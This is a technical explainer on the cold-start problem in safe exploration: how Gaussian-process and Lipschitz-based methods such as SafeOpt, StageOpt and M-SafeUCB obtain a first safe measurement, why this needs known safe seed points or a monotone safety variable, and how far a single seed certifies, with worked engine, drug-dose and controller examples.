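# The cold-start problem in safe exploration: obtaining a first safe dataset when the safe region is unknown

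## What is the cold-start problem in safe exploration?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system through experiments while avoiding harmful ones. It arises wherever a bad experiment could, for example, burst a pipe, wreck a machine or injure a patient. Two papers shaped much of the field. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by Schreiter and colleagues, dealt with machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines. It started the line of work called safe active learning, which chooses measurements to learn a function well while keeping each measurement safe with high probability. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, did the same for safe Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of an unknown function under the same safety restriction. They tested their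 algorithm, SafeOpt, on film recommendation and therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord.

The cold-start problem in safe exploration is having to collect the first safe data without any data to judge what is safe. Suppose an engineer has to calibrate a new engine. She picks a speed and a load, runs the engine, and measures a temperature that must stay below a critical value. (This simplifies the calibration problems that Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024) describe in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, where the temperature also depends on earlier speeds and loads.) She does not know which combinations overheat the engine. Measurements from this engine would let her estimate that, but she has none, and she can get one only by running the engine at a speed and load that may overheat it.

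An engineer who could accept a few ruined engines would not have this problem. In their review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) recommend starting ordinary Bayesian optimisation with about d + 4 trials at random or evenly spread settings, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. For speed and load, that makes about six trials. They exclude cases that call for cautious or safe exploration, since any of these trials could cause damage. They also distinguish safe Bayesian optimisation from constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which the search may break the limit as long as the final answer respects it.

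### Settings, measurements and two kinds of safe set

In this example, a setting x is a pair of speed and load. An unknown safety function q(x) gives the safety value of each setting, and x is safe when q(x) is at or above a threshold, taken to be 0 from here on. The engineer gets a safety measurement only after trying x, and that measurement, z = q(x) + ε, includes random noise ε.

The safe region is the set of settings that are actually safe, and it is unknown. The certified safe set is the set of settings that a model built from the data so far predicts to be safe with the required confidence. Exploration happens inside the certified safe set, in the hope that it lies within the safe region. The certified set includes dangerous settings if the model is overconfident, and leaves out most of the safe region if the model is too conservative.

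Somebody has to construct the safety value from a physical reading. For a high-pressure fluid system, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, use

z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max) / λ),

where ψ is the measured pressure, ψ_max the highest pressure the system can bear, and λ a scale that the engineer chooses. Far below the limit z is close to 1. At one λ below the limit it is 0.63, at the limit 0, and at one λ above it −1.72. A value of this kind carries more than a verdict, because it shows how near the limit a trial came, and a model can use that to predict the neighbouring settings. Not every system is so obliging. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, also treat systems where an unsafe trial destroys the test piece or aborts the experiment, so that the experimenter learns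 that the limit was crossed but not by how much.

### The model that judges safety

Most of this literature models q with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Of the 110 hardware studies of controller tuning and robotics that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, all but one used GPs as the model for Bayesian optimisation. A prior mean function and a kernel define the GP before any data arrive. The prior mean m(x) is the expected value of q at setting x, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values of q at settings x and x′. With the usual kernels, the correlation decreases as the settings move apart, and the lengthscale is the distance over which it decreases.

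Suppose the engineer has n measurements. Conditioning the GP on them gives a normal distribution for q(x) at every setting, with mean and variance

μₙ(x) = m(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹ (zₙ − mₙ)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here zₙ is the list of measured safety values and mₙ is the list of prior means at the same settings. The vector kₙ(x) holds the covariances between x and each measured setting, and the matrix Kₙ holds the covariances among the measured settings. The noise variance is s², and I is the identity matrix. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas in this form, with a prior mean that need not be zero.

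The vector zₙ − mₙ contains the difference between each measurement and its prior mean. The posterior mean at x is m(x) plus a weighted sum of these differences, with more weight on settings that correlate strongly with x. The posterior variance never exceeds its prior value k(x, x). Far from all the data, kₙ(x) is close to zero, so the posterior mean and variance are close to their prior values.

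Two tests for admitting a setting are common. The first admits a setting if its probability of being safe is at least 1 − γ, where the tolerance γ is the largest accepted probability that a chosen setting is unsafe. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) set γ = 0.05 in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*. The second admits a setting x if the lower confidence bound, μₙ(x) − βσₙ(x), is at or above the threshold, for some multiplier β.

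For a single setting under a GP, these are the same test in two notations. The probability that q(x) ≥ 0 is Φ(μₙ(x)/σₙ(x)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so γ = 0.05 corresponds to β = 1.645. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer require a probability of 0.977, which corresponds to β = 2. Li and colleagues apply their test to the noisy measurement z rather than to q itself, which adds s² to the variance and makes the test a little stricter. The only important difference between the tests is the justification for the choice of β.

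### One round of the loop

Safe active learning starts from an initial dataset D0, a handful of settings with their measurements, and a budget of further trials. One round goes like this:

1. Condition the safety GP on all the data so far. A second GP usually models the quantity that the engineer wants to learn, such as emissions or fuel use, though sometimes the safety value is itself that quantity.
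2. Work out which settings pass the safety test. They form the certified safe set.
3. Within that set, pick the setting with the highest score on an acquisition function, a measure of how useful a trial would be. A common choice is predictive entropy, which for a GP amounts to picking the setting where the second model is least certain.
4. Run the system at that setting and record both measurements.
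5. Add them to the data, re-estimate the models, and begin again.

Safe Bayesian optimisation has the same loop with a different score in step 3, one that also rewards settings likely to perform well.

Suppose the prior mean is 0 everywhere, the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the kernel is squared exponential, so that the correlation at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²) for lengthscale ℓ. If the only measurement so far is z = 1, which is comfortably safe, then at γ = 0.05 the certified safe set is everything within about 0.55 lengthscales of the measured setting. Beyond that distance, the posterior mean is too low and the standard deviation too high to pass the test. The next trial will probably fall near the edge of this small ball, where the uncertainty is greatest, and if it also comes out well, the safe set grows.

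### Why the loop cannot start

Without that one measurement, there is no data, so the corrections in both formulas disappear and the posterior is the prior, with mean 0 and variance k(x, x) at every setting. The safety probability is therefore Φ(0) = 0.5 for every engine and setting, which is below the required 0.95. The certified safe set is empty, and step 3 has no settings to choose from. The lower confidence bound doesn't certify any setting either, since 0 − β√k(x, x) is negative for every positive β.

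Adjusting the kernel does not help. Whatever the lengthscale or variance, a zero-mean GP gives any function q and its mirror image −q the same probability, so every setting is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Loosening the tolerance does not give a cautious start either, because the test admits nothing below γ = 0.5 and admits every setting, including the dangerous ones, at γ = 0.5. The prior contains no information about where the safe region lies. The zero mean is a convention, which Li and colleagues note suits data rescaled to average zero. A well-chosen non-zero mean is one of the remedies, but choosing it requires outside knowledge.

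The problem also arises outside GP methods, in a family of methods that relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that q never changes by more than L per unit of distance. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, a setting x counts as safe if some setting x′ already in the safe set satisfies l(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h, where l(x′) is the lower confidence bound at x′, d is distance and h is the threshold. If the safe set is empty, there is no x′, so the condition fails for every x.

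The lack of data also makes it hard to set the GP's hyperparameters (lengthscale, variance, noise level). These usually come from fitting the model to data, and Stenger and colleagues warn that such fits can be poor when observations are few. With no observations there is nothing to fit, so someone has to choose the lengthscale before the first trial, even though it determines how far one safe result extends to its neighbours. In the calculation above, doubling the lengthscale doubles the radius of the ball. If the true lengthscale is half the assumed one, the outer part of that ball should not be in the certified set.

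### Three meanings of "guaranteed safe"

In the strongest sense, a point is safe only if it is certain to satisfy the constraint. An engineer has this certainty when she can compute the constraint before running anything, and Stenger and colleagues call safety straightforward in that case. She can also have it for an unknown q if she knows L and knows that the noise never exceeds some bound E. She can then conclude from a measurement z at x′ that q(x) ≥ z − E − L·d(x, x′). Stenger and colleagues describe a method that relies on these two assumptions, but concede that finding a valid upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

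A weaker sense is that the setting is probably safe under a prior the user believes. Of all the engines possible under the GP given the data, at most a fraction γ would be unsafe at this setting. Zimmer and colleagues extend this to a whole campaign of N further trials. The probability of any failure stays within an accepted level δ if each trial's failure probability is at most δ/N, because the chance that at least one trial fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. For a hundred trials and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0005 per trial, which for single settings raises β from 1.645 to about 3.3. The theorem assumes most of what a user would want proved, namely that the GP correctly quantifies its uncertainty about the safety function.

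Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer caution against reading the per-trial figure as a failure rate. The figure describes a setting drawn independently at random, but the loop picks its settings with an acquisition function, and those may be unsafe more often. I think this is a problem mainly when the model is wrong. If the prior is exactly correct, the posterior probability holds however the loop chose the setting. But a search that favours uncertain settings near the boundary is well suited to finding those where a slightly wrong model is overconfident.

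The remaining sense drops the belief in a prior and asks for safety with high probability for every function in a stated class. Here q is fixed and only the noise is random. The class is usually a ball in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel. Its norm measures how large and how rough a function is by the kernel's standard, and the user supplies a bound B on the norm of q − m. Vignola and colleagues use a result of this type for the unknown dynamics of a system. For a function with a single output it reads: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies within βₙσₙ(x) of the posterior mean at every setting and after every number of measurements, where

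βₙ = B + √(2(Iₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

and Iₙ is the most information that n measurements could yield about the function.

By this formula, β exceeds 2.8 at δ = 0.05 before the first measurement, whatever B is, and then grows. Stenger and colleagues found that most of the applications they looked at instead fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3. In their judgement, this often voids the theoretical guarantee but still produces usefully cautious behaviour. They also cite Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), who traced the safety violations they reported to misspecified hyperparameters. Li and colleagues write that the guarantees typically presuppose well-chosen hyperparameters, an assumption that real applications rarely meet.

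### Where the guarantees begin

All of this applies to trials that the algorithm chooses. Earlier trials are usually assumed to be safe. The failure probability in Zimmer and colleagues' theorem covers trajectories n₀ + 1 to n₀ + N, and the theorem assumes that the first n₀ are safe. They write that, in practice, prior knowledge identifies a small safe region for those first trajectories. Li and colleagues likewise take D0 as given and require safety only from the next measurement on.

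SafeOpt and its relatives start from a seed set S0 of settings, called seed points, that someone, typically a domain expert, takes to be safe beforehand. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints and proves safety by induction, with the base case that the settings in S0 are safe by definition. Stenger and colleagues list a given initial safe set among the key assumptions of the approach, and recent work such as *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on mobile networks, still makes this assumption. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) calls the need for an initial safe point "unavoidable".

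Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound. They do not require a starting point that someone has already tried. Without some structural assumptions, they write, safety is "generally ill-posed", because nothing could certify any behaviour as safe.

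## Can a first measurement be guaranteed safe without a known safe point?

No, an engineer can't guarantee that her first trial will be safe unless what she already knows establishes that at least one setting is safe. Any method that does guarantee a safe first trial must therefore rely on assumptions that identify a safe setting, even if it claims to start without one.

### The impossibility argument

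Let F be the set of all safety functions that the engineer cannot rule out before the first trial. The argument has three premises.

1. She learns about q only by trying settings. Her first choice, x₁, therefore cannot depend on which function in F is the true one.
2. The limit applies to the first trial as much as to later ones.
3. She knows nothing that vouches for any particular setting. For every setting x, F contains some function with q(x) < 0.

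The third premise applies to x₁, so some function in F makes x₁ unsafe, and she had no grounds for excluding that function. The same is true of any other point she could have chosen, so no rule guarantees a safe first trial.

A first measurement can be guaranteed safe if and only if some setting is safe under every function in F. Such a setting is a known safe point, even if the engineer found it by calculation and nobody has tried it.

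People who prove safety theorems generally accept that a first measurement can't be guaranteed safe without a known safe point. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study a learner who picks an action each round and receives a noisy reward and a noisy cost. They call knowing a safe action "absolutely necessary" because the cost limit applies from the first round. *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data* (2020), on predictive control, likewise assumes a safe control input for the first time step.

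### What a random first pick risks

Choosing settings at random still cannot guarantee safety, but it makes the risk calculable. A uniform draw is unsafe with probability equal to the unsafe share of the space. If 65% of the settings are safe, one draw is unsafe 35% of the time. Five independent draws are all safe with probability 0.65⁵, about 12%, and on average 1.75 of the five are unsafe. Stenger and colleagues' rule gives six trials for two parameters, which lowers the chance that every draw is safe to about 7.5%. For five draws to have a 95% chance of all being safe, the safe region would have to cover about 99% of the space.

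A cleverer lottery does no better in the worst case. Suppose there are N settings, k of them unsafe, and the unsafe ones could be anywhere. Whatever probabilities the engineer attaches to the settings, her chance of failure averaged over all possible placements of the unsafe ones is k/N. At least one placement must therefore give her a chance of k/N or more, and the uniform draw gives exactly k/N every time. (She also has to know k to work out the risk, and with no data she doesn't.)

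A failed draw doesn't help her much with the next one. Under the zero-mean GP and kernel of the earlier example, a single unsafe measurement lowers the posterior mean around it and doesn't certify any other point as safe, so she has to draw again. With 65% of the space safe, she would break the limit 0.54 times on average before her first safe result. That may be tolerable when recommending films, but hardly when treating patients.

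Some methods can start without a known safe point because they don't guarantee that the first trial is safe. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) distinguishes "hard" enforcement, which requires zero violations in every round, from "soft" enforcement, which does not. Most work on soft enforcement uses optimistic estimates of the constraint as well as the reward, so the learner may try an action that could be safe but isn't known to be.

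### Why smoothness does not help at the start

A Lipschitz constant for the safety function limits how much its value can differ between settings, but not its overall level, so knowing one cannot guarantee that a first measurement is safe. Suppose a function q satisfies the Lipschitz bound and is safe at x₁. Subtracting a constant larger than q(x₁) gives a function that is unsafe at x₁ but has the same slope everywhere, so it satisfies the same bound. The same argument applies to continuity, which is a weaker assumption.

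The RKHS bound fares no better when the prior mean is zero, because q and its mirror image −q have the same norm.

Once q is known at one setting, L limits how much it can change nearby. If q = 1 at some x′ and L = 2, every setting within half a unit of x′ is safe. LoSBO, a method discussed in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), uses this reasoning to certify settings inside cones that start from measured points.

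*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves a related result for the case where the safe states are known but the system's dynamics are not fully known. No policy of the kind studied there can guarantee safety from a single observation. Under some further assumptions, an arbitrarily short stretch of history is enough, because it shows how the system has just been moving.

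### Assumptions that break the deadlock

Each of the following removes functions from F until at least one setting is safe under all that remain.

The simplest way to guarantee a safe first trial is for someone to supply a safe point. How much that point helps afterward depends on its margin, the gap between its cost and the cost limit. In Pacchiano and colleagues' setting, the learner's regret (its total loss compared with the best safe actions) grows with the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the known safe action's reward and cost and τ is the cost limit. With a limit of 0.5, a safe action costing 0.45 makes this ratio twice as large as one costing 0.4 with the same reward.

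A trusted prior can also guarantee a safe first measurement if its mean at some setting is far enough above zero for that setting to pass the safety test before any data arrive. The guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

An experimenter with a known model can calculate a safe point. Suppose a machine's position error is multiplied by a at each step if nobody corrects it, and a controller with gain K subtracts K times the error. The error is then multiplied by a − K, so it shrinks only if |a − K| < 1. If she knows that a lies between 1.2 and 1.8, then she knows before running the machine that every gain between 0.8 and 2.2 is safe, whatever the exact value of a.

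In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) derive a safe drug dose from their model's assumptions. Toxicity is a known increasing function g of the dose a, with g(0) = 0, multiplied by an unknown patient-dependent factor plus noise. A zero dose therefore has zero toxicity, which is below any positive limit τ. They write that the model needs no prior knowledge of a safe action, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues had called such knowledge absolutely necessary two years earlier. The two statements are compatible because the later model's assumptions already supply the safe action.

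A zero dose teaches nothing, though, and their estimator discards such rounds. The first useful measurement comes from a further assumption, a known upper bound M on the average toxicity of a full dose. Any dose is safe for the first patient if

g(a) ≤ τ / (κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) + M),

where κ bounds the scale of the noise and δ is the accepted probability that the patient's actual toxicity exceeds the limit. With τ = 0.5, M = 2, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.22. If g(a) = a, the first patient can receive up to 22% of the full dose.

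Finally, the engineer may know in which direction danger increases but not how fast it increases or where the limit lies, which is much less knowledge than a model requires.

### A variable that only adds danger

Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, a paper published at a conference the following year, build an algorithm on this idea. A setting has two parts, (s, x). The safety variable s runs from 0 to 1, and x stands for everything else. They model a danger function f, and a setting is safe when f(s, x) ≤ h, so that q = h − f in the notation used so far. They assume that

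- for every x, f never decreases as s increases;
- the setting (0, x) is safe for every x;
- at least one setting somewhere is unsafe;
- f has an RKHS norm of at most B, and the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of known scale R.

The second assumption makes a safe first measurement possible. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee one, because adding a large constant to f leaves it monotone and makes every setting unsafe. But if the engineer believes that each x has some safe value of s, without knowing which, then monotonicity implies that s = 0 is safe for each x.

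Losalka and Scarlett assume that every setting with s = 0 is safe, which they call natural because s = 0 is the most cautious choice. This is a large assumption, since it covers an entire edge of the space. On the 200 by 200 grid used in most of their experiments, it amounts to 200 known safe points, whereas SafeOpt needs one.

### How M-SafeUCB works

The algorithm, M-SafeUCB, puts a zero-mean GP on f. In each round it does the following.

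1. At every setting, compute the upper confidence bound μ(s, x) + βσ(s, x), a pessimistic estimate of the danger.
2. For each x, find the largest s at which this bound equals h. That setting is the candidate for x. If the bound exceeds h for every s, the candidate is (0, x). If it is below h for every s, x has no candidate, because all its settings already count as safe.
3. Among the candidates, choose the one with the largest standard deviation.
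4. Run the trial and update the GP.

If no x has a candidate, the algorithm treats s = 1 as safe for every x and picks the x that is most uncertain at s = 1. After the last round, it finds the largest s for each x whose bound was at or below h in any round. It then declares that s and all smaller values safe for that x.

Before any data arrive, the upper bound is β times the prior standard deviation at every setting. If h is smaller than this, step 2 assigns s = 0 to every x, so the first trial is at s = 0. A result well below h then lowers the bound nearby, and the candidates for neighbouring values of x move up from 0.

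Each of these trials either has an upper bound no higher than h or lies at s = 0, so its safety doesn't depend on monotonicity. If f dipped and rose again, the trials would still be safe as long as the confidence bounds held. The final answer does rely on monotonicity, because it declares everything below the boundary safe.

### What the theorems promise

The first theorem concerns regret, which here is the sum over all rounds of h − f(s, x), the distance by which each trial fell short of the limit. This is a sensible thing to minimise when benefit rises with danger, as with many cancer drugs. When the algorithm tries a setting whose upper bound is at or above h, and f is no lower than μ − βσ, the shortfall is at most 2βσ. Adding up over T rounds, Losalka and Scarlett show that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of order

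B√(T·I_T) + √(T·I_T·(I_T + ln(1/δ))),

where I_T is the information term from the earlier formula for β. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, I_T grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1), so the average shortfall per trial tends to zero.

The second theorem guarantees, with the same probability, that the final map of the safe region contains no unsafe setting and that any safe setting it leaves out has an f within ε of the limit, where ε = 2β_T√(8I_T/T). SafeOpt's corresponding guarantee requires a number of trials that grows with the number of settings in the reachable safe region, and it covers only settings the algorithm can reach from its seed points. Here every safe setting is reachable, because each x has its own path up from s = 0.

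M-SafeUCB suits problems where the danger and the benefit rise together. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) model the two separately, with an objective f of any shape and a safety function g that increases with s. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, discards values of x that cannot be part of the best safe setting, and expands the certified region only where a better result might lie outside it. Its trials do rely on monotonicity, because it may choose any s below the highest certified one without certifying that s separately.

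The regret bound for M-SafeOpt has a new factor, 1 + L_f/L′_g, where L_f is the fastest rate at which the objective can grow with s and L′_g is the slowest rate at which danger grows. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some constants of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose danger levels off just below the limit, at h − ϵ, before rising again. Distinguishing h − ϵ from h + ϵ takes on the order of 1/ϵ² noisy measurements, roughly 10,000 for ϵ = 0.01, and until then the algorithm cannot locate the edge of the safe region. If either constant is wrong, performance suffers but the trials stay safe, because the safety test uses neither.

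### What the experiments tested

In the first paper's simulated clinical trial, toxicity is 1/(1 + e^(−5da)) for dose d between 0 and 1 and rescaled age a between 0 and 2, with a limit of 0.9. By that formula, a first dose and age drawn uniformly from these ranges would be unsafe about 45% of the time. M-SafeUCB traced the boundary closely and never tried an unsafe setting. It did the same on two oscillating functions. On one of these, f(0, x) equals h for some values of x, so s = 0 is safe there with no margin.

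The competing algorithms, SafeOpt and PredVar (a version of Schreiter and colleagues' method), also stayed safe in the clinical simulation and found the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret, and SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation. PredVar, too, received all settings with s = 0 as known safe points, so that comparison tests exploration after the start.

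The tests were easy in other ways too. In the first paper, measurements were noiseless, each experiment ran five times, and β was a constant, 5 or 10, instead of the value in the theorems. In a pendulum task, the algorithm chose an initial torque and had to avoid swinging the pendulum past upright. Losalka and Scarlett changed the task's reward, partly so that zero torque would be safe from every starting position. The 2024 paper added noise to a similar task with a limit on angular speed, where M-SafeOpt and a multi-constraint version of SafeOpt performed similarly. In the paper's simulated trial of two drugs, M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe dose and its average regret fell towards zero, while both competitors kept choosing poor doses.

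The experiments also used safe points to set the kernel's initial variance, a step the algorithm's description leaves out. According to the supplement to the conference version, Losalka and Scarlett sampled two random points "known to be safe" and computed the variance of the values observed there. In the clinical simulation, toxicity at zero dose is 0.5 at every age, and one of the oscillating functions is 0 everywhere on the s = 0 edge, so two points from that edge would give a variance of zero. A useful estimate would need safe points with s above 0, which the theory does not provide. For the 2024 experiments, Losalka and Scarlett computed L_f and L′_g from the true functions on a fine grid. They also tried wrong values, and overcautious ones slowed convergence.

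### Where the assumption holds and where it fails

Speed is a good candidate for s, because a slower robot arm hits things less hard and a stationary one hits nothing. Losalka and Scarlett also suggest acceleration and torque. Torque works when the only danger is applying too much of it, as with their pendulum, which starts at rest and cannot reach the top without torque. It doesn't work for an arm holding a heavy load over someone's foot, because the load falls if the torque is zero.

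Even where danger rises with s, the lowest setting must be safe for every x. With one drug and patients of different ages, this means that a zero dose must be safe at every age, which is easy to accept. The requirement is stronger in the two-drug simulation, where x is the dose of the second drug. The simulation's formula gives a toxicity of 0.5 with neither drug and 0.88 with the second drug alone at its highest dose. A real trial would need separate evidence that the second drug alone is safe at every dose in its range. Similarly, the engineer calibrating her engine would have to be sure that zero load is safe at every speed.

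A controller gain can violate both assumptions. In the earlier machine, with a = 1.5, the safe gains lie between 0.5 and 2.5. Below 0.5 the correction is too weak and the error keeps growing, and above 2.5 the controller overshoots by more each time. If the engineer uses the gain as her safety variable s, M-SafeUCB begins at K = 0, where the error grows by half at every step. The algorithm may then repeat the failure, because step 2 falls back on s = 0 whatever the measurements there have shown. Step 3 favours uncertain settings, so the next trial may well be zero gain again with some other parameter changed. She could redefine s as the distance of the gain from 1.5, so that danger increases with s as required, but to pick 1.5 she must already know a safe gain.

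## How do expert-provided seed points start the process?

The algorithm first measures at one or more seed points that an expert has named, then expands the certified safe set outward from them. How far the set grows depends on the seeds' safety margin, but most of the theory requires only that the seeds be within the safety limit.

### What the papers assume about seeds

SafeOpt established the approach of starting from a seed set, S0, in 2015. The set can contain one or more settings. The original version uses one function as both the objective and the safety function, so a seed is a setting already known to perform acceptably.

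*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) also assumes a seed set, S0, because its GP has a zero prior mean. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. The safety theorem requires S0 to be non-empty and every setting in it to have q(x) ≥ 0, but it doesn't require a margin or an earlier measurement.

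StageOpt gets from this declaration to a first trial as follows.

1. Before any data arrive, it gives each seed a range of possible safety values from 0 upward. Every other setting gets the whole number line.
2. It applies the Lipschitz test from the first section, using the lower end of the range at x as l(x). At the seeds l(x) is 0, so only the seeds themselves pass.
3. The first trial therefore takes place at a seed.
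4. If the result is well above 0, l(x) rises and the test admits every setting within l(x)/L of the seed.

The algorithm only ever narrows these ranges, so a mediocre result doesn't remove a seed from the safe set. (A seed that turns out to be unsafe is a separate problem, and the first trial discovers it too late.)

A seed exactly on the limit satisfies the theorem's conditions but is useless for exploration. The theorem guarantees expansion only to settings reachable from S0, and each step requires q(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0, where ε is the chosen accuracy. A seed with a margin below ε therefore reaches no other setting.

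In their simulations, Sui and colleagues required seeds to exceed the safety limit by a margin. They set the limit half a standard deviation above the safety function's mean and accepted a seed only if its value was more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about 31% of settings are safe and 16% qualify as seeds, so the seeds came from roughly the safer half of the safe region.

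Safe active learning also began with this requirement, as Schreiter and colleagues' method requires some safe measurements before it can choose its own. Zimmer and colleagues extended the approach from single settings to trajectories. Their method requires a set of measured safe trajectories, rather than a single point declared safe, and these must calibrate the GP well enough for the failure bound to hold. In the ramp version, the initial trajectories also determine where exploration physically begins, because each new trajectory starts where the last one ended.

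Newer papers change other assumptions but still require seeds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) allows noise that varies between settings or often produces extreme values. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known bound on the safety function's norm with the assumption that random functions can be drawn from the same distribution as the unknown one. Both papers still assume a non-empty set S0 of safe seeds, which need not be safe by any margin. The 2026 algorithm also requires a measurement at one seed as input, and its safety guarantee begins with the second experiment.

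### Where seeds come from

In the medical example that motivates Sui and colleagues, physicians choose among many therapies and start from a few that are already well studied. Therapies similar to these should not differ too much in effect or safety, so they are natural ones to try next.

An engineer retuning a machine that already runs can use its current operating settings as the seed. For a new controller, she can start from hand-tuned settings or choose starting values with a model of the system, which Stenger and colleagues recommend for any type of model. They also note that manual tuning traditionally involves trial and error, so a hand-tuned seed may have been found only after somebody tried several bad settings on the same machine. In that case, the cold start happened during manual tuning, before anyone began counting violations.

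A seed has to be safe but doesn't have to perform well. Tokmak and colleagues (2026) tuned a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor balances a rod upright by turning the arm the rod is attached to. The rod swung visibly more around the upright position under the initial controller than under the one found after 20 iterations.

Experts have good reason to pick a seed near the middle of the area they believe safe. They rarely know exactly where the limit lies, and a modest error about its position, or a small disturbance from one run to the next, can make a setting near the edge unsafe while one in the middle stays safe. A central seed also tends to certify more settings as safe, because safety values are small near the edge. A safety function with Lipschitz constant L that falls to 0 at the boundary is at most L·D at a distance D from it.

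The safe area can be off-center within the search range. In the 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues, the seed for tuning a simulated robot arm had the lowest allowed value of one parameter and nearly the lowest of the other.

### How far one measured seed certifies

Suppose an expert supplies one seed and the first measurement there is z. Take the zero-mean GP of the earlier example, with prior variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel, and let ρ be the correlation at distance r from the seed. The posterior mean there is ρz/(1 + s²) and the posterior variance is 1 − ρ²/(1 + s²). Solving the safety test for the largest distance that passes gives

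r = ℓ √( ln( 1/(1 + s²) + z²/(β²(1 + s²)²) ) ).

With ℓ = 0.2, s = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 (so β = 1.645), a measurement of 1 certifies everything within 0.11 of the seed, the 0.55 lengthscales found earlier. A measurement of 0.3 certifies everything within 0.03. With one parameter running from 0 to 1, the first seed certifies 22% of the range and the second 6%. With two such parameters, they certify 3.8% and 0.3% of the area.

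Some safe measurements are too low to certify any point. The expression inside the logarithm exceeds 1 only if z is larger than βs√(1 + s²), which is 0.165 here. After a result of 0.1, not even the seed passes the test, so an algorithm that relies on the GP alone is stuck again. StageOpt avoids this by always keeping its declared seeds in the safe set.

A stricter tolerance raises this minimum. Spreading a 5% failure probability over a hundred trials, as in the earlier calculation, requires a β of about 3.3. A measurement of 1 then certifies a radius of only 0.056, and a measurement of 0.3 is no longer high enough to certify even the seed.

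Repeating the measurement helps a weak seed more than a strong one. Three measurements averaging 0.1 are enough to certify a seed. When the average is 1, even unlimited repetition extends the radius only from 0.110 to 0.112, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the distance to the seed, which averaging doesn't reduce.

A second seed can greatly extend the certified region. If two seeds both measure 1 and are up to 0.41 apart, the whole line between them is certified, while one seed alone certifies only 0.11 in that direction. The GP combines the two measurements, and a function with this lengthscale is unlikely to drop below 0 and recover in so short a gap. The result depends heavily on the assumed lengthscale, which an expert can hardly check with two measurements.

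### The Lipschitz certificate

The theory behind SafeOpt and StageOpt relies on the Lipschitz constant L instead. A seed with safety value q(x) certifies every point within a distance of q(x)/L as safe. If only a measurement z with noise of at most E is available, that distance becomes (z − E)/L. If L is valid, every certified point is in fact safe, and the certificate requires no prior distribution.

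How this radius compares with the GP's depends on L. Functions drawn from the GP in the example have slopes with a standard deviation of 1/ℓ = 5, but L must cover the steepest slope anywhere. If the engineer allows for three standard deviations, L = 15. With E = 0.2, a measurement of 1 then certifies a radius of 0.053 and a measurement of 0.3 certifies 0.007, well below the GP's 0.11 and 0.03. If she is confident that L = 5, the radii become 0.16 and 0.02. The certificate also treats each seed separately, so two seeds 0.41 apart don't reinforce each other.

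Normally distributed noise has no upper bound E, so Tokmak and colleagues (2025) use a bound that holds with high probability. They simulate many noise values from the assumed distribution and take the largest absolute value. With their settings and a single function, the first measurement needs 71 simulated values. In a test with heavy-tailed noise, a standard method tried unsafe settings and theirs did not, but the standard method assumed a noise scale of 0.00001, which was thousands of times too small over most of the range.

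They also avoid the separate constant L by using the RKHS norm from the first section. If the norm of q is at most B, then

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ B √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))).

With B = 2 and no noise, the seed values 1 and 0.3 certify radii of about 0.10 and 0.03. These almost match the GP's radii, but they hold for every function within the norm bound rather than for most functions under a prior. However, B is hard to know. Tokmak and colleagues scaled their synthetic functions to have a norm of 1 and used the same value for the simulated robot arm, whose true norm is unknown.

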